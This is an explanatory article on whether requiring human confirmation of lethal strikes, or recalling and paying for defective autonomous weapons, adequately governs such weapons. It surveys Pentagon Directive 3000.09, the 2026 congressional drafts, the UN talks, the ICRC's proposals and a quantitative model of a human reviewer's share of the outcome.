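# Human confirmation and product recall as ways to govern autonomous weapons

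## What do "human in the loop" and "product recall" mean for autonomous weapons?

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Armed forces already have some, such as warship guns that track and shoot down incoming missiles on their own. Even a land mine fits the definition. The worry is that such weapons will sometimes attack the wrong people. People commonly propose two simple responses. One is to require a human to confirm every lethal attack, which is usually called having a "human in the loop". The other is to treat the weapon as a defective product, like a car with bad brakes, by recalling it and making the manufacturer pay for the harm.

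### What makes a weapon autonomous

In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of armed conflict, describes how these weapons work. A person switches the weapon on, and its sensor readings then trigger the use of force. The sensors may measure heat, movement, shape, weight or sound. The weapon compares these readings with a "target profile", a generalised description such as the radar signature and speed of one type of military vehicle, and fires at whatever fits. So the person who activated it does not choose, and probably will not know, which object or person it will hit, or exactly when and where. Many states share this understanding, according to the ICRC (2026).

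Many sophisticated weapons fall outside the definition. A missile that steers itself to a target someone has already chosen is not autonomous in this sense, because it automates only the steering. The definition also does not depend on artificial intelligence. A mine has none, and the ICRC notes that air-defence systems generally run on simple rule-based software. Decision-support systems propose or rank targets for people, who then order the attack with other weapons. These systems may use AI extensively, but they are not autonomous weapons, because a person makes the decision. The boundary is not entirely clear, though, since someone who approves targets from a machine's list is also confirming a machine's choice.

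There is agreement on the core meaning of "autonomous weapon", but not on its exact limits. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, complains that no one can agree on what the term means. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots emphasizes the period after activation in which the weapon can apply force without direct human approval. This emphasis is useful because it raises the practical question of how long the period lasts and whether anyone is watching during it.

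### One attack, step by step

Suppose an armed drone is searching the countryside for enemy tanks. Its sensors detect a warm, moving object. Its software identifies the object as a T-80, a Soviet-designed tank, and selects it as the target from the objects in view. A person or a rule in the software then approves the strike, and the drone fires. Finally, a person or a machine assesses what the strike hit and whether it needs repeating.

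In *Military Robots and the Laws of War* (2009), P. W. Singer, a political scientist then at the Brookings Institution, set out a checklist that a machine might follow in the middle of a targeting sequence. The machine would check that the target is a T-80 tank, that it is inside an authorised free-fire zone, and that no friendly units or civilians are within 200 metres. If every condition is met, the weapon fires, with "No human command authority required." Singer argued that this checklist is inadequate because it starts too late. Deciding who counts as an enemy already requires judgment, he wrote, and is harder when fighters hide among civilians.

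With a human *in* the loop, the sequence stops at the approval step until a person says yes. The Predator, the armed drone that American crews in Nevada flew over Iraq and Afghanistan, worked this way. Remotely piloted drones may navigate by themselves, but they need human operators to select targets and fire, according to an older question-and-answer sheet from the ICRC. With the Predator, people also did much of the work of identifying and selecting targets. A rule that required only human confirmation would let the machine do all the earlier work and then show someone a picture and a yes-or-no question.

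With a human *on* the loop, the weapon carries out the attack sequence by itself while a person watches, and the attack goes ahead unless that person stops it. The standard example is a close-in weapon system such as the US Navy's Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun that defends a ship against missiles in the last moments before impact. The ICRC classes these guns as human-supervised because the user can cancel or suspend an attack.

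When a human is *out of* the loop, nobody approves the weapon's attacks or watches it after activation. Mines are the clearest existing example, since whoever laid one may be miles away or dead when someone steps on it. The ICRC calls mines "unsophisticated" autonomous weapons and points out that armies have used them with far less restraint than other autonomous weapons, with consequences severe enough to lead to treaties against them.

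The line between "on" and "out of" the loop is not very firm. *Warfare* (2026), an encyclopedia entry on lethal autonomous weapons, treats the difference as one of degree. It puts Phalanx and Israel's Iron Dome rocket interceptor out of the loop because a human's capacity to monitor and react is so far below the machine's. The ICRC describes what the operator can do in principle, while the encyclopedia entry describes what the operator is likely to manage in the time available. This disagreement does little harm for a gun aimed at missiles, but it would matter a great deal for a weapon aimed at people, because a stop button is useful only if the operator has time to press it.

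The same equipment can switch between the three positions. DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, quotes a description of one system that can run with a human in, on or out of the loop, "depending on the preference of the operator." A confirmation rule therefore governs how the equipment is set more than the equipment itself, so an inspector who examined the hardware could not tell whether its owner would follow the rule in a war.

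The phrase "human in the loop" is also vague. DiNapoli observes that it generally conveys some degree of direct human involvement in a process. The strict version, human confirmation, means that a person must approve each lethal attack before it happens. Many states and campaigners ask instead for "meaningful human control", under which people must understand and influence an attack enough to be responsible for it. United States policy uses a looser standard, "appropriate levels of human judgment", which does not require a person to approve each attack.

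In October 2025, the ICRC found that forces generally used autonomous weapons only against military objects such as missiles, radars and warships, mostly in places without civilians, and that an operator supervised almost all of them in real time. It also saw these limits loosening, with more interest in swarms, a wider range of targets, and offensive weapons such as loitering munitions, which circle over an area until they find something to attack. The debate over human confirmation is largely about these offensive weapons.

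### Who the wrong people are

The legal meaning of "the wrong people" comes from international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict. The ICRC's *Frequently asked questions* on military AI names three principles that any use of force must respect.

Distinction means attacking only fighters and military objects, and never civilians or fighters who are wounded or surrendering. If a weapon targets the utility trucks enemy soldiers drive, its users break this duty by releasing it where families are fleeing in similar trucks. Proportionality forbids an attack when the civilian harm its planners expect would be excessive compared with the concrete military advantage. A radar may be a lawful target, but flattening a full apartment block to destroy it may not be lawful. Precautions means taking every feasible step to avoid or reduce civilian harm, including calling off an attack when the facts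 change. For example, if an army has borrowed a bus to carry troops, an attacker who learns that the troops have got off must cancel the strike.

According to the ICRC, the duty to comply with the law falls on the people using a weapon, not on the weapon itself. But someone who launches an autonomous weapon has to judge in advance every strike it might make, over the whole area and time it is active. This is hard because a person can pass from lawful target to protected person within seconds, and a soldier laying down a rifle to surrender may look to a sensor much like one about to shoulder it. Much of the appeal of human confirmation is that it moves a judgment to the moment when the relevant facts exist, provided that the person confirming can see them.

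Under the same rules, a strike can kill civilians without anyone having broken the law, because the proportionality rule forbids only excessive civilian harm. A weapon could work exactly as its makers intended, in an attack that a lawyer had cleared, and still kill civilians. It would be a mistake to call every such death a malfunction, so the rules for faulty goods may be hard to apply to wartime killing.

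### "Just a product-recall issue"

The idea of recalling a killer robot goes back to a remark that Singer collected while researching *Wired for War*, a 2009 book on military robotics. In an op-ed of the same name that January, Singer (2009) asked whether the commander, the programmer or the inventor is responsible when a machine hits the wrong target. He quoted an unnamed scientist working for the Pentagon, who saw no legal or ethical problem unless the machine repeatedly killed the wrong people, and said that "then it is just a product-recall issue."

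Singer repeated the story several times over the following weeks. He disagreed with the scientist, though he is easily mistaken for an advocate of the scientist's view. In a February talk at the Carnegie Council, an ethics institute in New York, he warned against denial about the ethical and political problems of robotic war, then ironically conceded that he might be completely wrong and cited the scientist as evidence. The version in the Washingtonian magazine that March sets up the same joke at the scientist's expense. In Democracy Now!'s *Wired for War* interview, when the presenter asked what happens if a robot commits a massacre, Singer said without irony that he did not think people should look at the matter as the scientist did.

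The recall idea began as a remark. The scientist, as Singer quotes him, did not say who would order the recall, how many deaths amount to "repeatedly", or how an army would give up a weapon in the middle of a war. He also did not mention the families of the dead, and others have to add the idea of making the manufacturer pay. Taken literally, the remark is even odder, since a single wrongful killing would not trigger a recall.

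Product recall still makes some sense for autonomous weapons. Singer's catalogue of robot accidents includes an anti-aircraft cannon in South Africa that had a "software glitch" in 2007, fired in a circle and killed nine soldiers. If faulty software caused that, every gun running the same software had the same fault. Repairing all those guns would have protected other crews in a way that punishing one crew could not.

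Although Singer spread the recall line, he supported human confirmation. He proposed that robots use only non-lethal weapons autonomously and that a human authorise anything lethal. He also wanted people held accountable for failures, and wrote that a programmer whose mistake got a village blown up should face criminal prosecution, not just a fine that the employer's insurer would pay.

### Before the strike and after it

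Singer discusses a 2002 accident in which an American F-16 pilot over Afghanistan mistook flashes on the ground for enemy fire and dropped a 500-pound bomb without getting the required permission. The flashes came from Canadian troops on a night exercise. The bomb killed four of them and wounded eight, and the pilot was later found guilty of dereliction of duty. If an autonomous aircraft made the same mistake, human confirmation and product recall would address it in different ways.

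Human confirmation would require someone to look at the flashes and approve the strike before the bomb fell, in the hope that this person would refuse. It is meant to catch the error in front of that operator, but it doesn't change the software, which could propose the same target the next day. Operators can also ignore a confirmation rule. In the real case, the pilot was already required to get permission and went ahead without it.

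A recall is the organised withdrawal or repair of every unit with a safety defect. It would begin only after investigators had traced the error to something the whole fleet shared. It would protect the next group of soldiers training at night, but it would come too late for the four who died.

Product liability law makes a producer pay for injury caused by a defect in its product. It also applies afterwards, but it compensates people who have already been hurt. It requires a defect, so if the aircraft met its specification and a commander had sent it to the wrong valley, the manufacturer might owe nothing. The prospect of paying could make a manufacturer design more carefully, so liability may prevent some harm indirectly. But a company could compensate the families without fixing the software, or repair every aircraft without compensating anyone.

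### What "adequate" could mean

Whether either answer is good enough depends on what it is supposed to achieve, and there are at least four candidates.

One obvious test of these methods is whether they prevent wrongful deaths. The fair comparison is with what would otherwise happen, including human pilots misreading flashes on the ground, rather than with a war free of mistakes. A second test is whether, after an error, anyone finds the cause and removes it everywhere it occurs, in training and procedures as well as code. A third is whether the injured and the bereaved actually receive compensation, and how much they must prove first.

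The fourth is blame, which already worried military lawyers when Singer interviewed them. A Navy officer asked him to consider the Canadian case with an autonomous aircraft in place of the pilot. Would the programmers be accountable, or the squadron's commanding officer, or the senior commander who authorised the aircraft's use? Some people fear a responsibility gap, in which a machine causes a wrong for which no person can fairly be blamed. The ICRC disputes this, arguing that a human always decides to launch the weapon and remains accountable for that decision. *Warfare* grants that the operator is a better candidate for blame than the tool, but adds that when a machine behaves unpredictably, blaming whoever switched it on may seem unfair.

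A remedy can pass one of these tests and fail another. An insurer's settlement may support a family while no one answers for the death, which was Singer's complaint about fines. Prosecuting the programmer could leave the same family with nothing. If an operator approves every target the machine proposes, a court can blame the operator, but the approval step hasn't saved anyone.

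## Does any law require a human to confirm a lethal attack?

No treaty generally requires a person to confirm each lethal attack, and neither does United States policy. The law of armed conflict makes the people who use a weapon responsible for judging the attack, but it does not specify when they must do so. A commander may make the judgment hours before the weapon finds a target, as long as it still holds when the weapon fires. Most rules that governments have adopted or proposed require human involvement at some stage, but they differ on which stage, and few require it at the last step.

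### What the Pentagon requires

The main American rule is Directive 3000.09, a Pentagon policy that dates from 2012. The current version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires the armed forces to design autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. It does not require anyone to approve individual shots.

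The directive does not define "appropriate". Tan cites a 2016 statement in which American diplomats told the United Nations that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level of judgment depends on the setting. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, quote a more concrete reading by Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress. Sayler reads the directive as not requiring manual control, so a person could satisfy it by assessing the area and deciding to send the weapon, which could then operate by itself.

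There is a reasonable case for this flexibility, since a ship's gun has only seconds to stop a missile, and a sailor who had to approve each burst might respond too late. The same standard could in principle require much more human judgment for a drone hunting vehicles near a town. But such a flexible standard is hard to break. If an autonomous drone hit a bus and an investigator showed that nobody had looked at the bus, the officer responsible could still answer that the decision to launch the drone was the required human judgment.

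Some of the directive's other duties are firmer. A weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area its commander intended, and if it cannot, it must stop or get more input from an operator. This amounts to conditional confirmation, which applies only if the weapon can detect that it has reached its limits. The armed forces must also test weapons realistically and give operators clear procedures for switching functions on and off.

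The Department of Defense's *DoD Announces Update to DoD Directive 3000.09, 'Autonomy In Weapon Systems'* states that the purpose of the current directive is to minimise failures that could lead to unintended engagements, meaning attacks on people or objects that the operators did not mean to attack. The directive's glossary defines "minimising" as reducing such attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", a standard of reliability that allows some errors.

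### Who has to sign

The directive is much stricter about approving a type of weapon than about approving an attack, though the weapon's approval may come years before anyone fires it. Before an autonomous weapon enters formal development, three senior officials must approve it: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Before troops can use it, the policy under secretary and the vice chairman must approve it again, along with the under secretary for acquisition. The officials check, among other things, that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, and that lawyers have reviewed the weapon. If its algorithms, intended targets or operating environment later change substantially, it needs a new review.

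The directive exempts semi-autonomous weapons from the senior review. It also exempts supervised weapons that defend bases, crewed ships or deployed drones by attacking objects such as incoming missiles, and autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment. The directive does not cover mines. In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defence can waive the review for other weapons, but the human-judgment standard still applies.

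The directive does not ban any category of weapon, so the three officials could approve one that selects and kills people without further human input. Tan infers from the policy that the United States does not currently authorise any offensive, fully autonomous weapon, and knows of no report to the contrary, but the Pentagon has not directly confirmed that inference.

The line between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons therefore matters, but it can be hard to apply to a drone hunting tanks. If an operator picks out a particular formation of tanks and sends the drone after it, the drone counts as semi-autonomous. If the operator sends it after any T-80, it counts as autonomous, because the Department of Defense does not accept a model of tank as a "specific target group". Tan describes a case in between, in which a brigade launches a swarm of drones at a formation that aerial reconnaissance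 detected 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered to seek cover by the time the drones arrive. It is unclear whether the swarm may search for the tanks one by one, and whether the commander who approved the original target would be accountable for an unlawful strike.

Armed forces can choose to require human confirmation even where no rule demands it. Tan gives the example of the Altius, a drone made by the American company Anduril. The drone can carry out a whole mission while an operator watches, but Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator makes the final decision on whether to attack. This practice protects people only as long as the drone's users follow it.

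The directive is a policy, not a statute, so the Pentagon can rewrite it. Congress has mostly asked to be kept informed. As Basumallik and colleagues explain, the defence act for 2024 requires a briefing within 30 days of any change to the directive, and the act for 2025 requires annual reports on lethal autonomous weapons until the end of 2029. The act for 2026 requires an unclassified notice within 30 days of any waiver, giving the reasons and the expected duration, so Congress could receive the notice after the weapon was already on the battlefield.

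### The order to rewrite the directive

On 5 June 2026, President Trump issued National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), which ordered Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and review it every year. The memorandum has two aims that may conflict. Basumallik and colleagues quote its call for the "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command. A letter from Senator Gallego's office (2026) quotes its aim of eliminating "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". Neither passage requires human confirmation or rules it out.

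Hegseth had argued for haste in an AI strategy memo that January, writing that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Ruben Gallego, the senator who wrote the letter, argued that a rushed rewrite could lead to friendly fire and to civilian deaths in countries that host American forces. He also warned that an adversary might manipulate a hastily fielded weapon into causing such an incident, in the hope that the host country would close its bases or airspace to the United States.

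Tan wanted a modest update that would define target groups more tightly and settle where AI systems that plan attacks belong in the Pentagon's categories. The update was still pending in late July, with a deadline of 3 September. It is not clear whether the Pentagon has issued a new version since then, or what one would change, so the 2023 text is the latest that can be described with confidence.

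### The 2027 defence bill

Congress could turn the human-judgment standard into law. In June 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee put rules on autonomous weapons into its draft of the annual defence bill, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The rules came largely from a bill by two Democratic senators, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and the committee's Republican majority accepted them.

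The draft would put the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and the directive's review process into statute, and spell out some of what the phrase involves. Human operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, intervene, end an attack and take manual control. The weapon would have to keep records of the data and logic behind its choice of targets. The Pentagon would have to keep a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

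This goes further than the directive, which leaves room for weapons that nobody supervises, but it calls only for a human on the loop. The draft's only categorical ban would be on using AI or autonomy for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. The senators evidently could write a rule that reserves a decision for people, but they did not write one for conventional weapons. The draft also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomy and military AI.

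Basumallik and colleagues note that the Senate draft does not directly address the existing waiver, so it is unclear whether the Pentagon could still skip the review. The office that would have to make sure the weapons work as expected also faces a proposed budget cut of two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association.

The House draft was less strict. It gave the Pentagon a year to update its policy and required procedures for identifying the people responsible for authorising, supervising and ending the use of force. Those procedures might make it easier to assign blame after a wrongful strike, but they would not add a requirement for someone to approve a strike beforehand. The House also wanted the directive to cover software that only proposes targets. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Bryan Clark of the Hudson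 Institute, a think tank, called this a "big change".

The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a compromise text of the US defence bill on 8 December 2026. Negotiators based it on the committee's June draft and the bill the House passed on 22 July. It authorises about $1.14 trillion in spending, according to The Defense Post's *Final $1.14 Trillion US Defense Bill Leaves Out Iran War Limits* (2026). As of 9 December, it still needed votes in both chambers and the president's signature to become law.

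It is still unconfirmed whether the Senate's human-judgment rules survived the negotiation, so for now they are best treated as a committee's proposal. Even if they survived unchanged, they would legally require supervision but not confirmation.

### Anthropic's refusal

A supplier can demand more than the law does, as the American company Anthropic tried to do in February 2026. The Pentagon was using Anthropic's AI model, Claude, and wanted to be free to use it for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. In a statement on 26 February, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that such weapons might prove critical for national defence, but objected that current AI models were not reliable enough to power them. Anthropic offered to work with the Pentagon on improving reliability. It was not asking for a permanent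 rule that a person must confirm every strike.

The Pentagon replied that it did not want to build weapons that operated without human involvement, but would not let a company dictate its operational decisions. When Anthropic held out, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk, which also threatened its business with other defence contractors. Anthropic sued in March.

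One argument for letting suppliers set limits is that a company that has trained and tested a model has seen many of the ways it fails, while the officer using it may have seen very few. Few people would object if an engine maker refused to certify an engine for loads it could not bear. As long as no law requires human confirmation, a supplier's refusal to sell may be one of the few checks on a weapon before it is deployed.

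The case against letting companies set limits on how their weapons are used is that private executives would be making decisions about war that belong to an elected government. A commander might find mid-campaign that a tool will not do something the law allows. The limits could also vary between suppliers, and a company could loosen them under commercial pressure as easily as it imposed them.

Supplier limits are also fragile because the customer can switch suppliers. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon as the dispute came to a head. Under the published terms, the Pentagon would not use OpenAI's system to independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. The directive requires room for judgment, not control over each attack, so this clause alone may rule out very little. OpenAI also said that, as a technical safeguard,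 its models would run only in the cloud and not on the weapons themselves.

NSPM-11 could further weaken any single supplier's position, because it orders faster "onboarding of the most advanced AI models from multiple vendors", as quoted by Basumallik and colleagues. Anthropic's worry about reliability was serious, but a contract is a poor way to decide when a machine may kill, because it binds only one company and one customer and stops applying when the customer leaves.

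### The talks at the United Nations

A rule that binds every army would require a treaty. States have been discussing one since 2013 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 agreement that restricts arms such as incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so a single government can block a result. In 2019 they endorsed nonbinding guiding principles, one of which is that humans must retain responsibility for decisions to use weapons. The United Nations later set 2026 as its target for a binding ban on fully autonomous weapons, and Tan blames the lack of progress largely on disagreements over how to define them.

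The convention's group of government experts adopted a text in September 2026. The group's 2025 drafts called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which combined two rival terms. The United States prefers "judgement", while many supporters of a treaty want "control", which suggests that people can still affect what the weapon does after launch. "Context-appropriate" lets the amount of both vary, much as "appropriate" does in the Pentagon's directive. A navy could accept such wording and keep its automatic guns. Governments could accept it while disagreeing about whether someone must approve each strike by a drone over a city.

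The convention's Review Conference then agreed in November on a two-year mandate for the talks, but left the legal form of any outcome undecided. The result could still be anything from a binding treaty to a political declaration.

The United States says the existing law of armed conflict already covers autonomous weapons. In a 2018 paper for the expert group, it argued that autonomy can reduce civilian deaths by making attacks more accurate, and it has worried that a broad ban would block such weapons. Russia also considers existing law sufficient. It accepts that people should keep control of these weapons, but wants each state to decide how, and does not accept that control has to be direct. In November 2025, both countries voted against a resolution on autonomous weapons in a General Assembly committee, while 156 states voted for it.

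China has said since 2018 that it supports a ban, but it defines the banned weapons narrowly. A weapon would have to be lethal, operate without any human control, be impossible to stop once launched, kill indiscriminately, and learn in ways that exceed human expectations. An ordinary loitering munition with an abort button would fall outside that definition, and probably no army would want a weapon that met it.

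More than 120 states want a binding treaty. Many of them, with Austria among the most active, favour two tiers of rules. The treaty would ban weapons that people cannot meaningfully control or use lawfully, and regulate the others by limiting, for example, where and for how long they may operate. A regulated weapon could still attack without anyone's approval, so even these states are mostly asking for less than human confirmation. Sceptics can also ask how anyone would verify such a treaty, since an operator may be able to remove the need for human approval by changing a setting.

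### A ban on weapons that target people

The ICRC has recommended new binding rules since 2021. It wants states to ban autonomous weapons whose effects their users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. Like Stop Killer Robots, it also wants a ban on autonomous weapons designed or used to apply force against people. For other autonomous weapons, the rules would limit the targets, area, duration and scale of use. Users would have to keep these weapons away from civilians and supervise them closely enough to intervene.

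The ban on targeting people comes closest to a rule of human confirmation. A weapon is not autonomous if a person chooses its specific target, so the ban would require a human to choose every person whom a weapon targets. Autonomous weapons could still attack radars and tanks without such a choice. The ban would not protect any crew inside a tank, because it applies only when the weapon's target is a person rather than a vehicle.

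The 1997 Mine Ban Treaty is probably the nearest thing to a confirmation rule now in force, though it covers only one sort of weapon. It prohibits mines that explode because of a person's presence, proximity or contact, but not mines that a soldier sets off by command. In effect, its members can use a mine against people only if a human decides to set it off. The United States, Russia and China never joined. Five countries that border Russia left over the winter of 2025–26, saying they needed to be free to use mines in their defence.

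The practical argument for extending this idea to other weapons is that people are harder to classify than machines, because their legal status can change within seconds. Some supporters also believe that having a machine select a person for death violates human dignity, even if the choice is correct.

Opponents reply that sensors may improve, and that a machine could lawfully attack soldiers in some places, such as a fortified front line with no civilians. If an army cannot use an autonomous weapon there, it might shell the whole area instead. Radio jamming is a harder problem for the ban, because a drone that needs a person to choose its target is of little use once the enemy has cut its link to that person. An army that obeyed the ban could therefore be at a disadvantage against one that ignored it. Under the ICRC's proposal, armies would have to accept that disadvantage when the target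 is a person.

### What each text demands at the moment of attack

The differences are easiest to see by asking what a person must do just as the weapon is about to fire.

| Text | Status | What a person must do at that moment |
|---|---|---|
| Law of armed conflict | Binding | Call off the attack if it becomes clear that the target is protected; no separate approval |
| Mine Ban Treaty | Binding on its members | Set off any mine used against people by command |
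| Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Pentagon policy, under orders for an update | Nothing in general, if the judgment at launch was "appropriate"; give further input if the weapon asks for it |
| Senate committee draft | Proposal; survival in the compromise unconfirmed | Be able to supervise, intervene and take manual control |
| House draft | Proposal | Nothing new, but procedures must identify who is responsible |
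| Anthropic's terms | Contract condition that the Pentagon rejected | Play some part in selecting or attacking the target |
| UN experts' 2025 drafts | Not binding | Exercise whatever judgement and control suit the context |
| China's proposed ban | Proposal | Very little, if someone can still stop the weapon |
| Two-tier treaty | Proposal | Keep meaningful control, without necessarily approving each attack |
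| ICRC's proposed rules | Proposal | Choose the target if it is a person; supervise if it is an object |
| Strict human confirmation | Not a general rule in any of these texts | Approve every lethal attack |

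## What can a person confirming an attack actually check?

If an army adopted the strict rule, a person would have to approve every lethal attack. That person could catch a mistake only by seeing or knowing something the machine had missed. Someone with only the machine's picture and label can do little more than judge whether the label looks plausible. Someone with separate evidence, and time to consult it, might catch most of the errors. Experiments broadly support this, although few involve military personnel. They also show that people reject good advice as well as accept bad advice.

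### Why a human check might save lives

A person can know things about a place that no sensor records. If software flags six men carrying long metal objects to a farmhouse at dawn, an operator who has watched the valley for weeks may know that it is harvest time and that the objects could be farm tools.

A second look also helps for a purely statistical reason. Suppose software wrongly flags one civilian in ten, and a reviewer misses one in ten of those errors. If the two make mistakes for unrelated reasons, only one civilian in a hundred is approved for attack.

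The reviewer can also refuse, and even their hesitation protects whoever is in the picture. A reviewer who expects to be held accountable for a strike has a reason to check more carefully. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking, appears to vary with accountability. DiNapoli quotes Brian Burridge, a British air chief marshal, who thought the law expects a person to weigh up the situation rationally and make the final judgment before an attack.

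DiNapoli cites three law professors, Crootof, Kaminski and Price, who list nine roles for a human in an automated decision, including correcting errors, slowing the process down, protecting the dignity of those affected, taking the blame, and keeping a job. A confirmation rule is mainly meant to correct errors, but an operator could slow the process down and take the blame without ever catching an error.

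### What the reviewer needs

Peter Asaro, a philosopher who campaigns against autonomous weapons, argues that a lethal decision is legitimate only if a trained and well-informed person is accountable for it and has time to deliberate. To catch errors, a person confirming an attack needs time, independent information, skill and real authority to reject it.

Lack of time is the most obvious problem. The US Army's C-RAM gun shoots down incoming rockets and mortar rounds, and an operator certifies each target. The operator has so little time that a former operator, quoted by DiNapoli, described the job as just pressing a button. *Loyal Wingmen, Artificial Intelligence, and Cognitive Enhancement* gives the example of a fighter pilot who, rushing through a list of targets rapidly supplied by an escort drone, may not notice that one is a civilian aircraft. Extra seconds may not be enough, though.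 According to *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists' use of AI, earlier findings are mixed on whether time pressure makes automation bias worse, and the answer may depend on the task.

Independent information comes from a source other than the machine's own sensor, such as a second camera, a radio intercept or a call to troops nearby. Raw video from that sensor is a partial substitute, because a reviewer may interpret it differently from the machine, but the reviewer still won't see a child hidden from the sensor by a wall.

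A reviewer also needs the skill to recognise a T-80 tank in a blurred thermal image, and knowledge of what the software usually mistakes for one. The reviewer's authority to refuse an attack is harder to judge from outside. If operators must write a report for every refusal but not for an approval, they have a good reason to approve attacks even when they are allowed to refuse.

The United States delegation to the United Nations talks said that an operator "only reflexively pressing a button to approve strikes" would exercise little judgment, if any (quoted in Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020, *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*). The delegation was arguing against "control" as a standard, and added that automation can be a way to carry out human judgment.

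### An illustration with 1,000 people

In a hypothetical example, a system observes 1,000 people, of whom 50 are fighters and 950 are civilians. It flags 45 of the fighters (90%) and 95 of the civilians (10%). A manufacturer could fairly advertise the system as 90% accurate, yet 95 of the 140 people it flags, about two-thirds, are civilians.

Most of the flags are wrong because civilians outnumber fighters by 19 to 1, so flagging 10% of civilians produces more flags than flagging 90% of fighters. If half of the 1,000 people were fighters, the same system would flag 450 fighters and 50 civilians, and only one flag in ten would be wrong. A reviewer who has heard "90% accurate" and doesn't know how rare fighters are would expect about 14 of the 140 flags to be wrong, when 95 are.

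A reviewer who sees only the machine's display and rejects 30% of the flagged civilians would leave about 67 approved for attack. A reviewer who has independent evidence and rejects 90% would leave about 10. Both satisfy a rule that a human must confirm each attack, but the first approves attacks on about seven times as many civilians.

The example overstates how well both reviewers would perform, because it assumes that neither rejects any real fighters. In practice, reviewers would reject some, and an army might press them to be less strict.

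### Measuring the person's contribution

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, proposed a way to measure how much a person adds to decisions like these. They measure causal responsibility, meaning how far the person's choices affect what happens, which is different from moral or legal blame. For a weapon that classifies targets and an operator who decides whether to attack, their formula is:

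Resp(Z) = H(Z | Y) / H(Z) = H(X | Y) / H(X) = [H(X, Y) − H(Y)] / H(X)

Y is whether the machine classifies a person or object as a target. X is the operator's choice to attack or hold fire. Z is what happens, which here always matches X because the operator makes the final decision.

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. It is the sum of each option's probability times its base-2 logarithm, with the sign reversed. Entropy is zero when the outcome is certain and one bit for a fair coin toss. H(X) is the uncertainty about the operator's choice, H(X | Y) is the uncertainty that remains given the machine's classification, and H(X, Y) is the uncertainty about the choice and the classification together. The score runs from 0, when the machine's output fully determines the operator's choice, to 1, when the choice is independent of that output.

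Suppose reviewers never attack anyone the machine has not flagged. The reviewer who sees only the display approves attacks on about 112 of the 1,000 people, so H(X) is about 0.50 bits. Someone who knew the machine's classifications would be sure of the outcome for the 860 unflagged people and uncertain only about the 140 flagged ones. The uncertainty is about 0.73 bits for each flagged person, and 14% of the people are flagged, so H(X | Y) is about 0.10 bits. The share of uncertainty that remains is therefore 0.10 / 0.50, or about 20%.

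| Reviewer | Fighters attacked | Civilians attacked | Reviewer's share of the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves every flag | 45 | 95 | 0% |
| Sees only the display | 45 | about 67 | about 20% |
| Tosses a coin for each flag | about 23 | about 48 | about 38% |
| Has independent evidence | 45 | about 10 | about 44% |

A reviewer who approves every flag contributes nothing, because their choices only copy the machine's. A high score shows that the reviewer affects the outcome, but not that they improve it. Tossing a coin earns almost twice the score of studying the display, because a coin is hard to predict.

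A conscientious operator can also end up with a very low score. Douer and Meyer describe the skill of a person or machine by its detection sensitivity, or how well it separates real targets from things that resemble them. In their calculations, the operator's share fell below 20% when the machine's sensitivity was more than double the operator's, and was close to zero when it was three times as high. An operator who knows the machine is that much better should usually defer to it, so the confirmation step adds little even if nobody is lazy or rushed.

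The operator's share rises again if the operator and the machine's designers value the outcomes differently. With a machine three times as discerning as the operator, the operator's share was less than 10% when both needed similar evidence before attacking, but 40–50% when their evidence thresholds differed more than tenfold. An operator who minds killing civilians much more than the designers did would therefore have more influence, and would use it to overrule the machine.

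Douer and Meyer conclude that broad policies of keeping a human in the loop are misleading, which seems right as a warning against counting button presses. But a low human share is not always a bad sign, because a reviewer would have almost nothing to correct if the machine made almost no mistakes. Their calculations also assume that the operator is rational, knows how accurate the machine is and has a source of information unrelated to the machine's, and they leave out time. As a result, the human's share can be the same in the loop or on the loop, though in practice it matters whether an attack goes ahead when the operator does nothing.

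### Testing the model on people

The model describes what an ideal operator would do. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) tested it on 60 students at Tel Aviv University. The students played factory inspectors who had to decide whether a rectangle on a screen came from a batch of intact items or a batch of longer, defective ones. A red or green light showed an automatic classifier's verdict. Half the students got rectangles that were easy to tell apart and the rest got ones that were hard to tell apart. Every student worked with both a good classifier and a poor one.

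The model's predictions were mostly close. It predicted that students with the easy task and the poor classifier would have an 87% share of the outcome, and they had 85%. The large error was for students with the hard task and the good classifier, whose predicted share was 12% but whose measured share was 46%. A second experiment with 30 students repeated this condition and found 43%. Across six experimental conditions, the predicted and measured averages had a correlation of 0.98, so the model ranked the conditions well despite badly underestimating the share in this one.

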